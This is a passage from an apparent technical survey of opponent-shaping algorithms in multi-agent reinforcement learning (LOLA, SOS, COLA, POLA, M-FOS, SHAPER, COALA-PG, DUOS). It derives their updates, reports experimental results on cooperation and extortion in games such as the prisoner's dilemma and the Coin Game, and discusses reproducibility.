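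Exploitation through learning can also arise without anyone designing a shaper. *Learning, exploitation and bias in games* (McNamara, Houston and Leimar, 2021) models groups of young animals that learn which of two roles to take, where one role pays better and not everyone can have it. An individual can profit by influencing the others to learn the worse role. *The evolutionary consequences of learning under competition* (McNamara, Dall and colleagues, 2024) reports that, in models of competition for resources, learners readily evolve a bias in how they value different actions. In such groups, a learner that values each action at exactly what it pays can do worse than a biased one.

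## Algorithms that differentiate through the opponent's next update

A naive learner's next update follows from a formula, so an agent that knows the formula can calculate how a change in its own policy would alter that update. Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, or LOLA, builds this calculation into the agent's gradient. Foerster and colleagues introduced LOLA in 2017, and researchers later designed SOS (2018), COLA (2022) and POLA (2022), each to fix one of its faults.

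### Deriving LOLA

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of two agents' policies, V₁ and V₂ their expected returns, and ∇₁ and ∇₂ the gradients in θ₁ and θ₂. Where a naive learner raises V₁(θ₁, θ₂) with θ₂ fixed, a LOLA agent raises

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂).

Δθ₂ is the step that the opponent would take if it were a naive learner with learning rate η. This step depends on θ₁, because what pays for the opponent depends on what the first agent does. If the step is small,

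V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + Δθ₂ · ∇₂V₁(θ₁, θ₂).

The added part is positive when the opponent is about to move in a direction that helps the first agent. Differentiating the whole expression in θ₁ gives three terms:

- The own gradient, ∇₁V₁, is all that a naive learner uses.
- The anticipation term, (∇₁∇₂V₁)Δθ₂, corrects the own gradient for where the opponent is about to be. It takes the opponent's step as given.
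- The shaping term, η(∇₁∇₂V₂)∇₂V₁, multiplies the effect of the agent's policy on the opponent's step by the effect of that step on the agent's return.

Foerster and colleagues kept the first and third terms and left the anticipation term for later work. With δ for the agent's own learning rate, their update is

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ[∇₁V₁ + η(∇₁∇₂V₂)∇₂V₁].

### Why the shaping term favours reciprocity

This formula does not reward cooperation as such. In the prisoner's dilemma without memory, where the agents cooperate with probabilities x and y, the opponent's slope is −1 − x, so the opponent moves towards defection faster when the first agent cooperates more. The shaping term therefore pushes the first agent further towards defection.

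With memory the result changes. Let the first agent cooperate with probability a after the opponent has cooperated and d after it has defected, while the opponent cooperates with probability y regardless of the past. In a long match, the opponent's slope is then

−1 − d + (a − d)(4 − 2y).

At a = d = y = 0.5, the slope is −1.5. A small increase in a raises it by 3 times as much, and a small increase in d lowers it by 4 times as much. The first agent's payoff rises by 3.5 per unit of y. With η = 0.1, the terms are:

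| | Slope in a | Slope in d |
|---|---|---|
| Own gradient | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| Shaping term | 0.1 × 3.5 × 3 = 1.05 | 0.1 × 3.5 × (−4) = −1.40 |
| LOLA's total | 0.30 | −2.15 |

A naive learner would lower a and d equally, so it would still respond to cooperation and defection in the same way. The LOLA agent instead cooperates more after cooperation and much less after defection. If both agents move by a tenth of their slopes, then after two updates a is 0.59, d is 0.06, and the opponent's slope has risen from −1.5 to 0.77, which means the opponent's own gradient now favours cooperation.

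The result depends on η, the learning rate the LOLA agent assumes for its opponent. When η is below about 0.07, the shaping term for a is too small to outweigh the agent's own gradient, so a falls along with d.

### LOLA's original results

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA on a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 0, −1, −2 and −3, using exact returns and derivatives. Pairs of LOLA agents finished with an average payoff of −1.06 per round, compared with −1.98 for pairs of naive learners. When the agents had to estimate the derivatives from sampled games, the LOLA pairs' average fell to −1.17, and the standard deviation across runs rose from 0.19 to 0.34.

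The paper also reports a tit-for-tat probability of 81% for LOLA with exact derivatives and 20.8% for naive learners. The 20.8% can't be the share of naive pairs that cooperated, since their average payoff would then have been about −1.8. The payoffs are better evidence of cooperation than the tit-for-tat probabilities.

They also paired different learning rules. Second-order LOLA assumes that its opponent is a LOLA agent rather than a naive learner. The row agent's payoff comes first:

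| | Naive | LOLA | Second-order LOLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Naive** | −1.99, −1.99 | −1.54, −1.28 | −1.46, −1.46 |
| **LOLA** | −1.28, −1.54 | −1.04, −1.04 | −1.14, −1.17 |

An agent earns more by switching from naive learning to LOLA, whichever of the three rules the other agent uses. Against LOLA, a second-order agent earns −1.17, less than the −1.04 a first-order agent would earn. A naive learner facing LOLA earns less than its opponent, but more than it would against another naive learner and more than its security value of −2. LOLA earns less than the −1 of mutual cooperation, so this is not profitable exploitation either. A naive learner later fared far worse against DUOS.

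The round-robin tournament in "Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness" added four older algorithms: two kinds of Q-learner and two policy hill-climbers, one of which changes its learning rate according to whether it is winning. Each pair played 1,000 episodes of 200 rounds. LOLA had the highest average in the prisoner's dilemma and came near the middle in matching pennies. None of the other entrants tried to shape its opponent, so the tournament provides evidence that LOLA can steer ordinary learners but little evidence about how well it resists exploitation.

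In the original Coin Game experiments, LOLA agents playing each other took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time, while naive learners took coins indiscriminately. Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the game for *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* and fixed bugs in the original code, one of which gave every tied coin to the red player. They concluded that the bugs made the original results impossible to reproduce. In their version, LOLA agents often took each other's coins.

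### SOS: convergence

Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, found a simple game in which LOLA makes both players worse off than naive learning would. Two people sit on a tandem bicycle facing opposite ways and push with forces x and y. Their payoffs are

2x − (x + y)² and 2y − (x + y)².

Each player wants to pedal forwards, but both lose unless their forces roughly cancel. Naive learners can settle at any point where x + y = 1, and their payoffs then sum to zero.

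At such a point, each rider's own gradient and anticipation term are zero, but the shaping term is not. The first rider predicts that if it pushes harder, the second will ease off. With a learning rate of 0.1, this adds 0.4 to its slope. The prediction would be correct against a naive learner, but the second rider makes the same prediction, so both push harder until x + y reaches 4/3, where they average −4/9 each. Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour "arrogant".

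Dropping the shaping term and keeping the other two gives an older method, LookAhead, which stays at the good points but mostly defects in the prisoner's dilemma. Stable Opponent Shaping, or SOS, interpolates between the two:

own gradient + anticipation + p × shaping, with p between 0 and 1.

SOS calculates p by two rules at every update and uses the smaller value. The first rule lowers p when the shaping term would otherwise cancel or reverse LookAhead's direction. The second applies near a fixed point, where all the players' own gradients are close to zero. It sets p to the squared length of those gradients taken together, so shaping fades out as the players approach the point.

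Letcher and colleagues proved that with a small enough learning rate, SOS converges to a stable fixed point if it starts near one, and that it can converge only to fixed points. The proof of local convergence assumes that all players use SOS and that the game's matrix of second derivatives is invertible at the fixed point. The tandem game doesn't meet the second condition because its stable points form a line, so the proof doesn't cover it. In experiments on that game, SOS reached the right equilibria in all 300 runs.

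In the prisoner's dilemma, SOS matched LOLA almost exactly over 300 runs, and both mostly played tit-for-tat. Convergence alone does not favour cooperation, because a game can have bad stable points as well as good ones. Letcher and colleagues set the threshold for the second rule low in this game to keep SOS away from the bad ones. SOS also needs more information than LOLA's basic formula, because p depends on the gradients of all the players, and it still treats the opponent as naive.

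### COLA: two shapers that each assume the other is naive

A LOLA agent assumes that its opponent is a naive learner, so two LOLA agents mispredict each other's steps. A second-order agent instead assumes that its opponent is a LOLA agent, so two second-order agents also mispredict each other. Repeating the correction may not help. In the tandem game with a learning rate of 1, the step taken at a stable point grows with each order, from 0 for a naive learner to 4 for a LOLA agent, 12 for a second-order agent and 28 for a third-order agent.

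Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022), in *COLA*, replaced this regress with a pair of equations. If f₁ and f₂ are the two agents' updates, each a function of both agents' parameters, and α is the learning rate, the updates are consistent when

f₁ = α∇₁V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + f₂) and f₂ = α∇₂V₂(θ₁ + f₁, θ₂).

Each agent then shapes the step its opponent will actually take. COLA represents f₁ and f₂ as neural networks and trains them, using randomly drawn parameters, to reduce the mismatch between the two sides of each equation. The agents then use the trained networks to update their policies.

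Willi and colleagues proved that removing this inconsistency is not enough to prevent arrogance, although earlier work had suggested that it caused LOLA's arrogance. In the tandem game with α = 1, the updates f₁ = f₂ = −2(x + y + 1) satisfy both equations, so each rider predicts the other perfectly. These updates still move each rider by −4 at every stable point, which takes them away from a good equilibrium.

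Consistency makes learning steadier at high learning rates. In a zero-sum game with payoffs −xy and xy, LOLA and SOS spiral outwards at any rate above 1, while the linear solution to COLA's equations converges at every rate. Willi and colleagues also tested a single-shot ultimatum game, where one player proposes to split $10 either 5–5 or 8–2 and the other can reject the unfair split. At a high learning rate, only COLA reliably reached the fair split.

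The prisoner's dilemma results are less clear. At a rate of 0.03, every method defected, as the calculation with a small η suggests. At a rate of 1, COLA learned a noisy strategy resembling tit-for-tat and earned close to the best joint payoff, but LOLA and SOS, which lack consistency, learned a cleaner tit-for-tat. COLA's networks also solved the equations much less accurately here than in most of the other games, so the cooperation is hard to attribute to consistency.

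### POLA: dependence on how the policy is written

Many different sets of parameters can produce the same behaviour. Suppose one agent stores the log-odds of cooperating and another stores half that number. After a gradient step with the same learning rate, the second agent's log-odds change four times as much. In LOLA, such differences can affect both how fast the agents learn and which equilibrium they reach. When Zhao and colleagues initialised two neural networks with different weights but the same policy, a single LOLA update gave them very different policies.

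Their remedy, proximal LOLA or POLA, penalises changes in behaviour instead of changes in parameters. The first agent's new parameters are the θ that maximises

V₁(θ, θ₂*(θ)) − β·D(θ₁, θ),

where θ₂*(θ) is the φ that maximises V₂(θ, φ) − β′·D(θ₂, φ).

D measures how much two policies differ in their action probabilities, averaged over situations, and β and β′ set the strength of the penalties. If the maximum is unique, two agents that behave identically before the update also behave identically after it. POLA reduces to LOLA when D is the squared distance between parameters and the returns are replaced by first-order approximations. In practice the agent can only approximate the maximum with many small gradient steps, so the update still depends somewhat on the parameters.

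The main test used a prisoner's dilemma equivalent to the original LOLA one. The policies were a plain table of five numbers, a neural network, or a transformed table in which changing one number affects several situations. The entries below are probabilities of cooperating, averaged over 20 runs and both agents:

| Method and policy | Both cooperated | Only the opponent defected | Only the agent defected | Both defected |
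|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA, table | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| LOLA, neural network | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| LOLA, transformed table | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| POLA, table | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| POLA, neural network | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.02 |
| POLA, transformed table | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.18 |

LOLA learns perfect tit-for-tat with the plain table but mostly defects with the neural network. POLA cooperates with all three policy representations but is more forgiving, especially with the neural network. Zhao and colleagues also found that POLA cooperated more than LOLA when the networks remembered the whole match, and in the Coin Game, where POLA pairs came close to the maximum cooperative score.

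### The cost in experience

SOS and COLA have no measured sample efficiency in the prisoner's dilemma, because their agents used exact returns and played no rounds. COLA's networks must first be trained, however, and for games with one parameter per player, Willi and colleagues used 120,000 batches of 8 parameter pairs, or nearly a million pairs. They left scaling COLA to deep reinforcement learning for future work.

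When agents have to learn from play, second derivatives take many games to estimate. An ordinary policy gradient multiplies each reward by a sum with one random term for every round so far. LOLA's estimate of ∇₁∇₂V₂ multiplies the reward by two such sums, one for each agent. With memoryless policies, a constant reward and a variance of 1 for every term, the ordinary estimate for round t has a variance of t and LOLA's has a variance of t². At round 50, LOLA would therefore need 50 times as many games to reach the same noise level. Averaging over batches and subtracting a baseline from the rewards both reduce the noise, and Foerster and colleagues used 4,000 games per batch. Second-order LOLA needs third derivatives, which they considered too noisy to estimate this way.

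POLA adds an inner optimisation on top. In the Coin Game, Zhao and colleagues used batches of 2,000 games with 50 steps each. Each of the 200 steps within an update needed three batches:

200 × 3 × 2,000 × 50 = 60 million steps per update.

A LOLA update in the same experiments needed two batches, or 200,000 steps. LOQA's shorter Coin Game run used 154 million steps, fewer than three POLA updates. Zhao and colleagues plotted their learning curves against the small steps within updates, which they regard as real policy changes. Measured this way, each POLA step uses only 1.5 times as much experience as a LOLA step, and they say that correcting for this would not change their conclusions. They also tried reusing games to save experience, but the agent learned reciprocity much less reliably when they did this for its own steps.

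Nearly all of this play takes place in a simulator, where the agent runs the opponent's actual policy. Without access to that policy, the agent has to estimate it from the opponent's moves. Zhao and colleagues' version of POLA with an opponent model used 200 batches of real play (20 million steps) between updates. It did almost as well as the version with full access, though somewhat worse in the Coin Game. For LOLA in the original Coin Game, replacing the opponent's parameters with an estimate cut the share of own-colour coins from about 80% to 60%. Even with an opponent model, the agent still needs the opponent's payoffs, an assumed learning rule and, for POLA's simulated games, the rules of the environment.

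The family is therefore sample-efficient only when much of the required information is provided rather than learned through play. In small games with known payoffs, a LOLA update requires no play. With neural networks and unknown opponents, POLA is the more reliable method but uses a lot of experience. When Aghajohari and colleagues tested POLA on Coin Game boards larger than 3 × 3, it did not reach strong reciprocity even with full access.

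### When the opponent is not a naive learner

Two shapers can harm each other even when neither is meant to exploit the other. Willi and colleagues tested this in Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other. A driver who swerves alone loses 1, and both lose 100 if neither swerves. At a high learning rate, pairs of SOS agents crashed, as did pairs of LOLA agents using the first-order expansion. COLA agents swerved, and so did LOLA agents that differentiated the return without expanding it. Swerving guarantees at least −1, so the agents that crashed fell far below their security value while playing against copies of themselves. SOS's convergence guarantee did not prevent this because it requires a small learning rate.

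POLA does well against an opponent that always defects. In the prisoner's dilemma with full memory and in the Coin Game, its trained policies earned close to 0, the most possible against a constant defector in those games. But Zhao and colleagues' own results suggest a stronger test. In one version of their game, cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by 0.45 and raises its partner's by 0.55. When policies are plain tables, the average POLA policy in that version cooperates 45% of the time after a round in which only its opponent defected, and almost always after its opponent cooperated.

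An opponent that alternates between defecting and cooperating would earn about 0.17 per round against this average policy, compared with 0.10 for mutual cooperation. The policy would earn about −0.05, when it could guarantee 0 by always defecting. This is exploitation by all three definitions. Policies from individual runs may be more or less exploitable than the average. LOLA learned exact tit-for-tat in the same setting, so POLA's greater reliability with neural networks doesn't make it harder to exploit in general.

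LOLA's apparent resistance to higher-order shapers also turned out to be narrow. Second-order LOLA is only one possible attacker, and it also follows a local gradient. Foerster and colleagues left open whether an opponent using a global search could exploit LOLA. Five years later, *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* reported that M-FOS had learned to exploit it. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), M-FOS earned more than the mutual cooperation payoff of −1 per round against every opponent in its prisoner's dilemma tests, including LOLA. Since no outcome gives the pair a higher total than mutual cooperation, LOLA must have earned less than −1, which makes this profitable exploitation.

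M-FOS trains across 100 of its opponent's updates, while LOLA predicts only its opponent's next update and assumes M-FOS is a naive learner. M-FOS exploits the way LOLA updates, so a test of LOLA's final policy could miss this weakness.

Later researchers still use this approach. *Preference-based opponent shaping in differentiable games* (2024) assumes full access to the opponent's learning algorithm, rewards and gradients. In Lee and colleagues' 2026 tournament, a version of LOLA that estimates its opponent's policy from observed moves came second in the prisoner's dilemma, ahead of M-FOS and a similar version of POLA.

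## Algorithms that learn to shape opponents over many episodes

LOLA and its successors compute an opponent's next update from a formula for how that opponent learns. Another family of shapers doesn't need the formula. These algorithms train against learning opponents over many lifetimes, try different sequences of policies, and keep those that earn the most reward over a whole lifetime. This takes much more training, but it lets a shaper plan for an opponent's hundredth update as well as its next one.

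### The meta-game

These algorithms play the same meta-game as R-FOS, in which each move is the choice of a policy for a whole match (most of the papers call a match an episode). *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* defines the state as the pair of policies from the last match, or a record of play if the opponent's policy is hidden, and the reward as the agent's return over the next match. Between matches, the opponent updates its policy by its own learning rule, which moves the meta-game to a new state.

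The opponent's learning is part of the shaper's environment. As long as the opponent's learning rule stays the same, the shaper faces an ordinary single-agent problem and can use any standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It does not need derivatives of the opponent's update or knowledge of the opponent's payoffs.

A small example shows what a solution looks like. Consider again the simple learner that picks always cooperate or always defect before each 20-round match, depending on which would have earned more against its opponent's last policy. Suppose that its opponent, the shaper, can play only tit-for-tat or always defect:

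| Learner's policy | Shaper's policy | Shaper earns | Learner's next policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | Tit-for-tat | 0.95 | Always cooperate |
| Always defect | Always defect | 1.00 | Always defect |
| Always cooperate | Tit-for-tat | 3.00 | Always cooperate |
| Always cooperate | Always defect | 5.00 | Always defect |

If the learner starts by defecting, a shaper that maximises its payoff one match at a time defects throughout and averages 1.00 per round. Over a lifetime of five matches, the best plan is to play tit-for-tat in the first four matches and defect throughout the last, for an average of (0.95 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 5)/5 = 2.99 per round. The shaper gives up 0.05 per round in the first match to change what the learner does in the second.

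With more policies to choose from, it could do even better. For example, Press and Dyson's extortioner would keep this learner cooperating and earn 3.73 per round in long matches. Maximising lifetime return against such a learner therefore leads towards extortion, even though extortion is not part of the objective.

### M-FOS against naive learners and LOLA

M-FOS solves the meta-game with a small neural network. In matrix games, the network takes in each player's five cooperation probabilities and outputs five new ones for the agent. The researchers trained it over lifetimes of 100 matches with two general-purpose methods: PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, and a genetic algorithm, which mutates many copies of the network and keeps the best.

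The main results table in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* gives the better of the two methods for each opponent, and an appendix separates them. In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays −1, mutual defection −2, lone defection 0 and lone cooperation −3. M-FOS's payoff comes first:

| Opponent | M-FOS trained with PPO | M-FOS trained with the genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|
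| Naive learner | −0.51, −2.14 | −0.75, −1.69 |
| LOLA | −1.03, −1.02 | −0.73, −2.09 |
| Naive learner with a tuned starting policy | −0.84, −1.52 | −0.67, −1.86 |

The PPO version of M-FOS pushed the naive learner below its security value of −2. It played tit-for-tat until the learner cooperated, then alternated between an extortion-like policy and outright defection. The learner took only one gradient step after each match, so it was always responding to a policy that M-FOS had already dropped.

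To test how much this delay mattered, the researchers gave a learner M-FOS's next policy and let it take a thousand gradient steps towards the best response. M-FOS still earned −0.71, using a policy close to Press and Dyson's extortion strategy. The delay explains some of M-FOS's gain over mutual cooperation, but most of that gain remains when the opponent responds almost perfectly.

Whether M-FOS exploits LOLA depends on how M-FOS is trained. M-FOS exploited LOLA when trained with the genetic algorithm, but came very close to mutual cooperation when trained with PPO. Someone who used only PPO would therefore have missed LOLA's weakness. A separate M-FOS agent was also trained for each opponent, so the table does not show how any of these agents would do against an opponent that was not part of its training.

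In Chicken, M-FOS lost to LOLA, earning −0.94 to LOLA's 0.87. M-FOS starts each lifetime with a random policy, and after one update LOLA usually drives straight, so M-FOS must swerve or crash. When M-FOS also learned its opening policy, it could commit first, and it earned 0.5 to LOLA's −1.5.

### Training shapers against each other

Two M-FOS agents that train together each treat the other as part of the environment, so they are naive learners at the meta level. To keep them from settling on defection, the researchers first paired each agent only with naive learners, then gradually raised the chance that it met the other M-FOS agent until it met no one else. The agents finished with scores of −1.01 each, almost full cooperation, and most of their final policies were close to tit-for-tat. Fung and colleagues describe this as a different algorithm from M-FOS trained against naive learners,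 because it leads to reciprocity, while training against naive learners usually leads to exploitation.

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* offers an explanation for why changing partners gradually works. Two shapers that had learned to extort naive learners in the prisoner's dilemma were paired with each other. An extortioner's policy makes it profitable for its partner to cooperate more, so both shapers learned to cooperate. Shapers that trained only with other shapers never escaped mutual defection, but those that trained in a mixed group with naive learners came to cooperate, even if they had all started by always defecting.

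A shaper learns from the naive learners that its policy can change what a partner does later. Without them, two defecting shapers get no evidence that reciprocity would earn them more reward.

The same researchers also found that pairs of LOLA agents cooperated when they looked a few updates ahead but earned little when they looked many updates ahead. When the researchers trained a new naive learner against a fixed policy from the pairs that looked 20 updates ahead, the policy extorted the learner, so the pairs' low payoffs came from two agents trying to extort each other.

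Cooperation between M-FOS agents is less dependable in the Coin Game. The original paper reports a total of 20.56 points per agent over a lifetime of 16 episodes, compared with 4.25 for a pair of PPO learners. Lee and colleagues ran the released code with three seeds and got 8.74, 14.44 and 22.42. Only the last passed their preset threshold of three quarters of the published score. M-FOS exploited a PPO learner more reliably in the same game. The original paper reports 44.26 points for M-FOS and −24.62 for PPO. In the reproduction, two of three seeds passed that test, and the average gap was larger than in the original.

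### SHAPER

When M-FOS cannot see its opponent's policy, it needs two recurrent networks, which are networks with memory. One chooses the moves within a match, and the other reads the record of the last match and outputs a list of numbers that adjusts the first. Khan and colleagues replaced both with a single recurrent network, SHAPER, whose memory carries over between matches and resets only at the end of a lifetime. The memory covers earlier events in the current match, which the agent needs for retaliation, and how the opponent has changed between matches, which it needs for shaping.

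They compared SHAPER with M-FOS and with the Good Shepherd, an earlier shaper that keeps one policy for the whole lifetime and has no memory of its own. The opponents were naive learners that started each lifetime untrained. The shaper's payoff comes first, per round in the matrix games and per episode in the grid games:

| Game | SHAPER | M-FOS | Good Shepherd | Two naive learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
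| Prisoner's dilemma | −0.1, −2.8 | −0.6, −2.3 | −1.0, −1.3 | −2.0, −2.0 |
| Matching pennies | 0.9, −0.9 | 0.8, −0.8 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma on a grid | 22.4, 21.5 | 15.5, 23.9 | 16.2, 24.4 | 5.6, 5.6 |
| Coin Game | 4.6, −3.4 | 3.1, 2.3 | 5.4, −4.2 | 0.5, 0.3 |

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, SHAPER exploited the learner almost as much as possible. The learner scored −2.8, close to the −3 a player gets by always cooperating with a defector, and well below the −2 it could have guaranteed itself by always defecting.

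The result was different in the grid version of the dilemma, where players walk around collecting "cooperate" and "defect" coins. When one player fires a beam at the other, the mix of coins each holds sets its chance of cooperating. SHAPER picked up most of the coins early in a lifetime, especially the defect coins. The learner was left with cooperate coins, earned some reward by using them, and kept collecting them. Both players finished with about four times what two naive learners earned. A shaper that maximizes only its own return therefore does not necessarily hurt a naive learner.

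In the Coin Game, the memoryless Good Shepherd earned more than SHAPER. Khan and colleagues attribute this to the board, which often shows what the players have just done. For example, if both players and a coin are on the same square, both players have almost certainly just gone for that coin. An agent can use this information to retaliate without remembering anything.

They also found that a meta-trained agent could hold back a beginner by reaching every coin first. Some of a shaper's advantage over a beginner in this game may therefore come from skill at collecting coins. They recommend checking whether the beginner can learn against an ordinary trained player. If it cannot, the shaper's high score is little evidence of shaping.

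In a test of SHAPER's memory, the memory was reset between matches of matching pennies. This reduced SHAPER's payoff from 0.5 to 0 when matches lasted 2 rounds, but the payoff stayed at 0.5 when they lasted 100 rounds, because a long match contains enough moves to work out the opponent's current policy from scratch. In another test, using the prisoner's dilemma, the opposing learner stopped updating after two matches. SHAPER responded by exploiting the frozen policy and earned −0.8, while a version without the long memory earned −1.25.

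SHAPER's training method, artificial evolution, also made a large difference. The M-FOS scores in the table for the two grid games come from the same method. When trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, M-FOS earned only 7.4 in the grid version of the dilemma. Evolution works over long lifetimes because it needs only the total score, but it is also why SHAPER plays billions of rounds before deployment.

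### Meta-Value Learning and COALA-PG

A lifetime's total score does not show which of its thousands of moves were responsible. Gradient methods try to assign that credit. Meta-Value Learning, which Lee and colleagues summarise, estimates a value for every pair of policies and lets each player follow the gradient of that value. In a meta-game, the value of a pair is the return of the current match plus the discounted value of the pair that comes after it:

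V(θ₁, θ₂) = R(θ₁, θ₂) + γV(θ₁′, θ₂′),

where θ₁′ and θ₂′ are the policies after both players have updated. A naive learner follows the gradient of R alone, and LOLA looks ahead by one predicted update, while V includes all the later ones. Meta-Value Learning extorts naive learners in the prisoner's dilemma. It has to read both players' parameters, however, and its value function has to be fitted afresh to each game.

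*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* introduces COALA-PG, which needs no access to the opponent's parameters. It corrects an error in how earlier methods assign credit when the opponent learns from a batch of games played in parallel.

Suppose the batch contains B games, and the shaper retaliates once, in one game, losing 2 points in that game. The retaliation also changes the opponent's next update, but only slightly, because the opponent averages over the batch. Suppose this change later earns the shaper 5/B more points in each of the B games. The total gain is B × 5/B = 5 points, so the retaliation has a net benefit of 3 points. An algorithm that follows only the game with the retaliation would count −2 + 5/B. With a batch of 16 this is −1.69, and the shaper would learn not to retaliate.

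COALA-PG credits each move with

(rest of the current match in its own game + later matches in all B games) / B

and adds up the resulting gradients over the batch. The paper proves that this estimate is unbiased, meaning that it equals the true gradient on average. M-FOS's update puts too much weight on the current match, which did no harm in its original matrix-game experiments because they used exact payoffs.

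The experiments used recurrent networks that learned from sampled play and were not told whom they faced. When COALA-PG agents faced only naive learners, they kept defection low at the start of a lifetime and exploited the learners towards the end. In groups that mixed COALA-PG agents with naive learners, the COALA-PG agents cooperated with each other. The same network trained with the M-FOS update defected in both settings.

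The researchers repeated the comparison in a two-player river-cleaning game. Apples grow faster when the river is clean, but cleaning takes time away from picking them. Either player can also freeze the other temporarily. COALA-PG agents earned more than agents trained with the earlier methods, shared the cleaning more evenly, and froze each other less often. Naive learners paired with a COALA-PG agent did most of the cleaning, but still earned more than they did with the other shapers.

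Only part of the COALA-PG results has been reproduced. Lee and colleagues rebuilt the algorithm from the paper because no code had been released. Against naive learners, two runs reached returns of 1.38 and 1.40 in a game where mutual cooperation gives a return of 1, and they learned faster than the original. In the mixed group, the rebuilt version scored 0.035 on a measure of recovery with a pass mark of 0.5. The reconstruction may be at fault, but the cooperative result is less secure than the result against naive learners.

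### Learning within a single match

All of these methods need an opponent that updates between matches and a shaper that observes it over many matches. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) removed this division between learner and shaper. Its agents are recurrent networks that remember only the current 100-round match. Each agent plays half of its training matches against another learning agent and half against a fixed policy with a one-round memory and five randomly drawn probabilities.

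The agent isn't told which kind of opponent it has, so it has to infer the opponent's policy from the first rounds and adjust its play without changing its parameters. Researchers call this in-context learning. Such an agent adapts within a match much as a naive learner does between matches, so another agent can shape it.

The agents learned to cooperate with each other under both training methods, A2C and PPI. A2C is a standard policy-gradient algorithm. PPI trains a network to predict the whole course of a match and uses it to simulate the consequences of each move. When the researchers removed the fixed policies from training, or told the agents at the start of each match whom they were playing, the agents ended in mutual defection. In both cases, the agents no longer had a reason to learn to infer an opponent's policy during play.

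To trace the mechanism, Weis and colleagues trained the agents in steps. They first trained one agent against fixed policies only, then froze it and trained a second agent against it. The second agent learned to draw the first into unequal cooperation, earning about 1.25 per round with A2C and 0.9 with PPI in a game where mutual cooperation pays 1 and mutual defection 0. Only the A2C agent meets the definition of profitable exploitation, since the PPI agent would have earned more from mutual cooperation. The researchers then trained two such extortioners against each other, and both moved towards cooperation. The cooperation lasted with PPI, but some A2C runs later fell back into defection.

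The PPI agents learned from 80 million rounds, less than a fifth of LOQA's total. These came from 200,000 matches between random policies, followed by 30 batches of 20,000 matches. The count excludes the rounds that the network simulates before each move.

With this method, agents learn to cooperate because they adapt to their opponents and can therefore be extorted. The frozen agent in the second step shows that a dedicated opponent can exploit this, at least before the agents have trained against each other. It is an open question whether the finished, cooperative agents would resist a newly trained exploiter.

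### DUOS

SHAPER, COALA-PG and the in-context agents keep everything they learn about an opponent in a network's memory. DUOS, the shaper that Lee and colleagues introduced, instead uses a separate network to update its policy after every match. The policy starts from a random initialization in each lifetime, and the update network stays frozen once meta-training ends.

The rule uses only the agent's own experience and payoff table. For each of the five situations in the prisoner's dilemma, its inputs are how often the situation came up, how often the opponent cooperated in it, the agent's probability of cooperating and the agent's average reward. The rule also has a memory of earlier matches. For instance, if "both cooperated" came up in 8 of 20 rounds and the opponent then cooperated in 6 of those 8, the first two inputs are a share of 0.4 and an estimated cooperation rate of (6 + 1)/(8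 + 2) = 0.7. The added constants give an estimate of 0.5 for a situation that never came up.

For each situation, the rule then changes the log-odds of cooperating, log(p/(1 − p)), by at most 1 in either direction. Starting from a probability of 0.5, five maximal increases give 0.73, 0.88, 0.95, 0.98 and 0.99. Even an ideal rule would therefore need about five matches to turn a random policy into reliable tit-for-tat.

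To train the rule, the program adds random noise to these changes and plays four lifetimes from the same starting policies. It reinforces noise that was followed by higher earnings than the average of the other three lifetimes, and discourages noise that was followed by lower earnings. Training does not differentiate through the game or the opponent's learning. The first stage gives 40% of the weight to play against copies, 40% to naive learners, and 10% each to opponents that nearly always cooperate or nearly always defect. A later stage adds trained exploiters.

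DUOS cooperates with a copy of itself, even though it exploits naive learners. Both copies cooperated in 93.4% of rounds over a lifetime of 50 matches and in 99.8% by the end, for an average of 2.93 points out of a possible 3. Copies from different training runs did about as well together. A variant trained only against copies settled on cooperation by the ninth or tenth match. The rule learned in the prisoner's dilemma also worked without retraining in two other games. Copies averaged 2.92 of a possible 3 points in Chicken and 3.79 of 4 in Stag Hunt, where two hunters do best by going after the same large animal.

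These results are partly due to the training objective. When DUOS trains against a copy, the program gives both players the average of their two payoffs. That average is 3 for mutual cooperation, 2.5 if one player exploits the other and 1 for mutual defection, so this part of the training is not a dilemma. Lee and colleagues point out that two copies of one rule in a symmetric game have the same expected payoff anyway, which makes the average a reasonable objective for a developer whose agents will often meet each other. But DUOS's cooperation with copies does not show that selfish training leads to cooperation. The M-FOS experiment is better evidence for that, because each M-FOS agent trained on its own reward.

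In the Coin Game, DUOS failed to learn to shape. The game has too many situations for the rule to change the policy separately in each, so a simpler version sorts play into nine scenarios, according to which coin each player last picked up. In each scenario, it multiplies an ordinary policy-gradient update by a number between −1 and 1. A multiplier of 0 would cancel the update, and a negative one would reverse it. After meta-training, all nine multipliers were between 0.99 and 1.00, which made the rule nearly the same as ordinary policy-gradient learning. Two copies averaged 0.014 points per step, hardly more than two players who take every coin.

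Lee and colleagues think the restricted form of the rule is the likely cause. It cannot be the only obstacle to cooperation, because the variant trained only against copies used the same form and reached 0.075. But that variant never had to influence a different kind of learner, and rescaling an ordinary update may not be enough to do so.

### ShapeLLM

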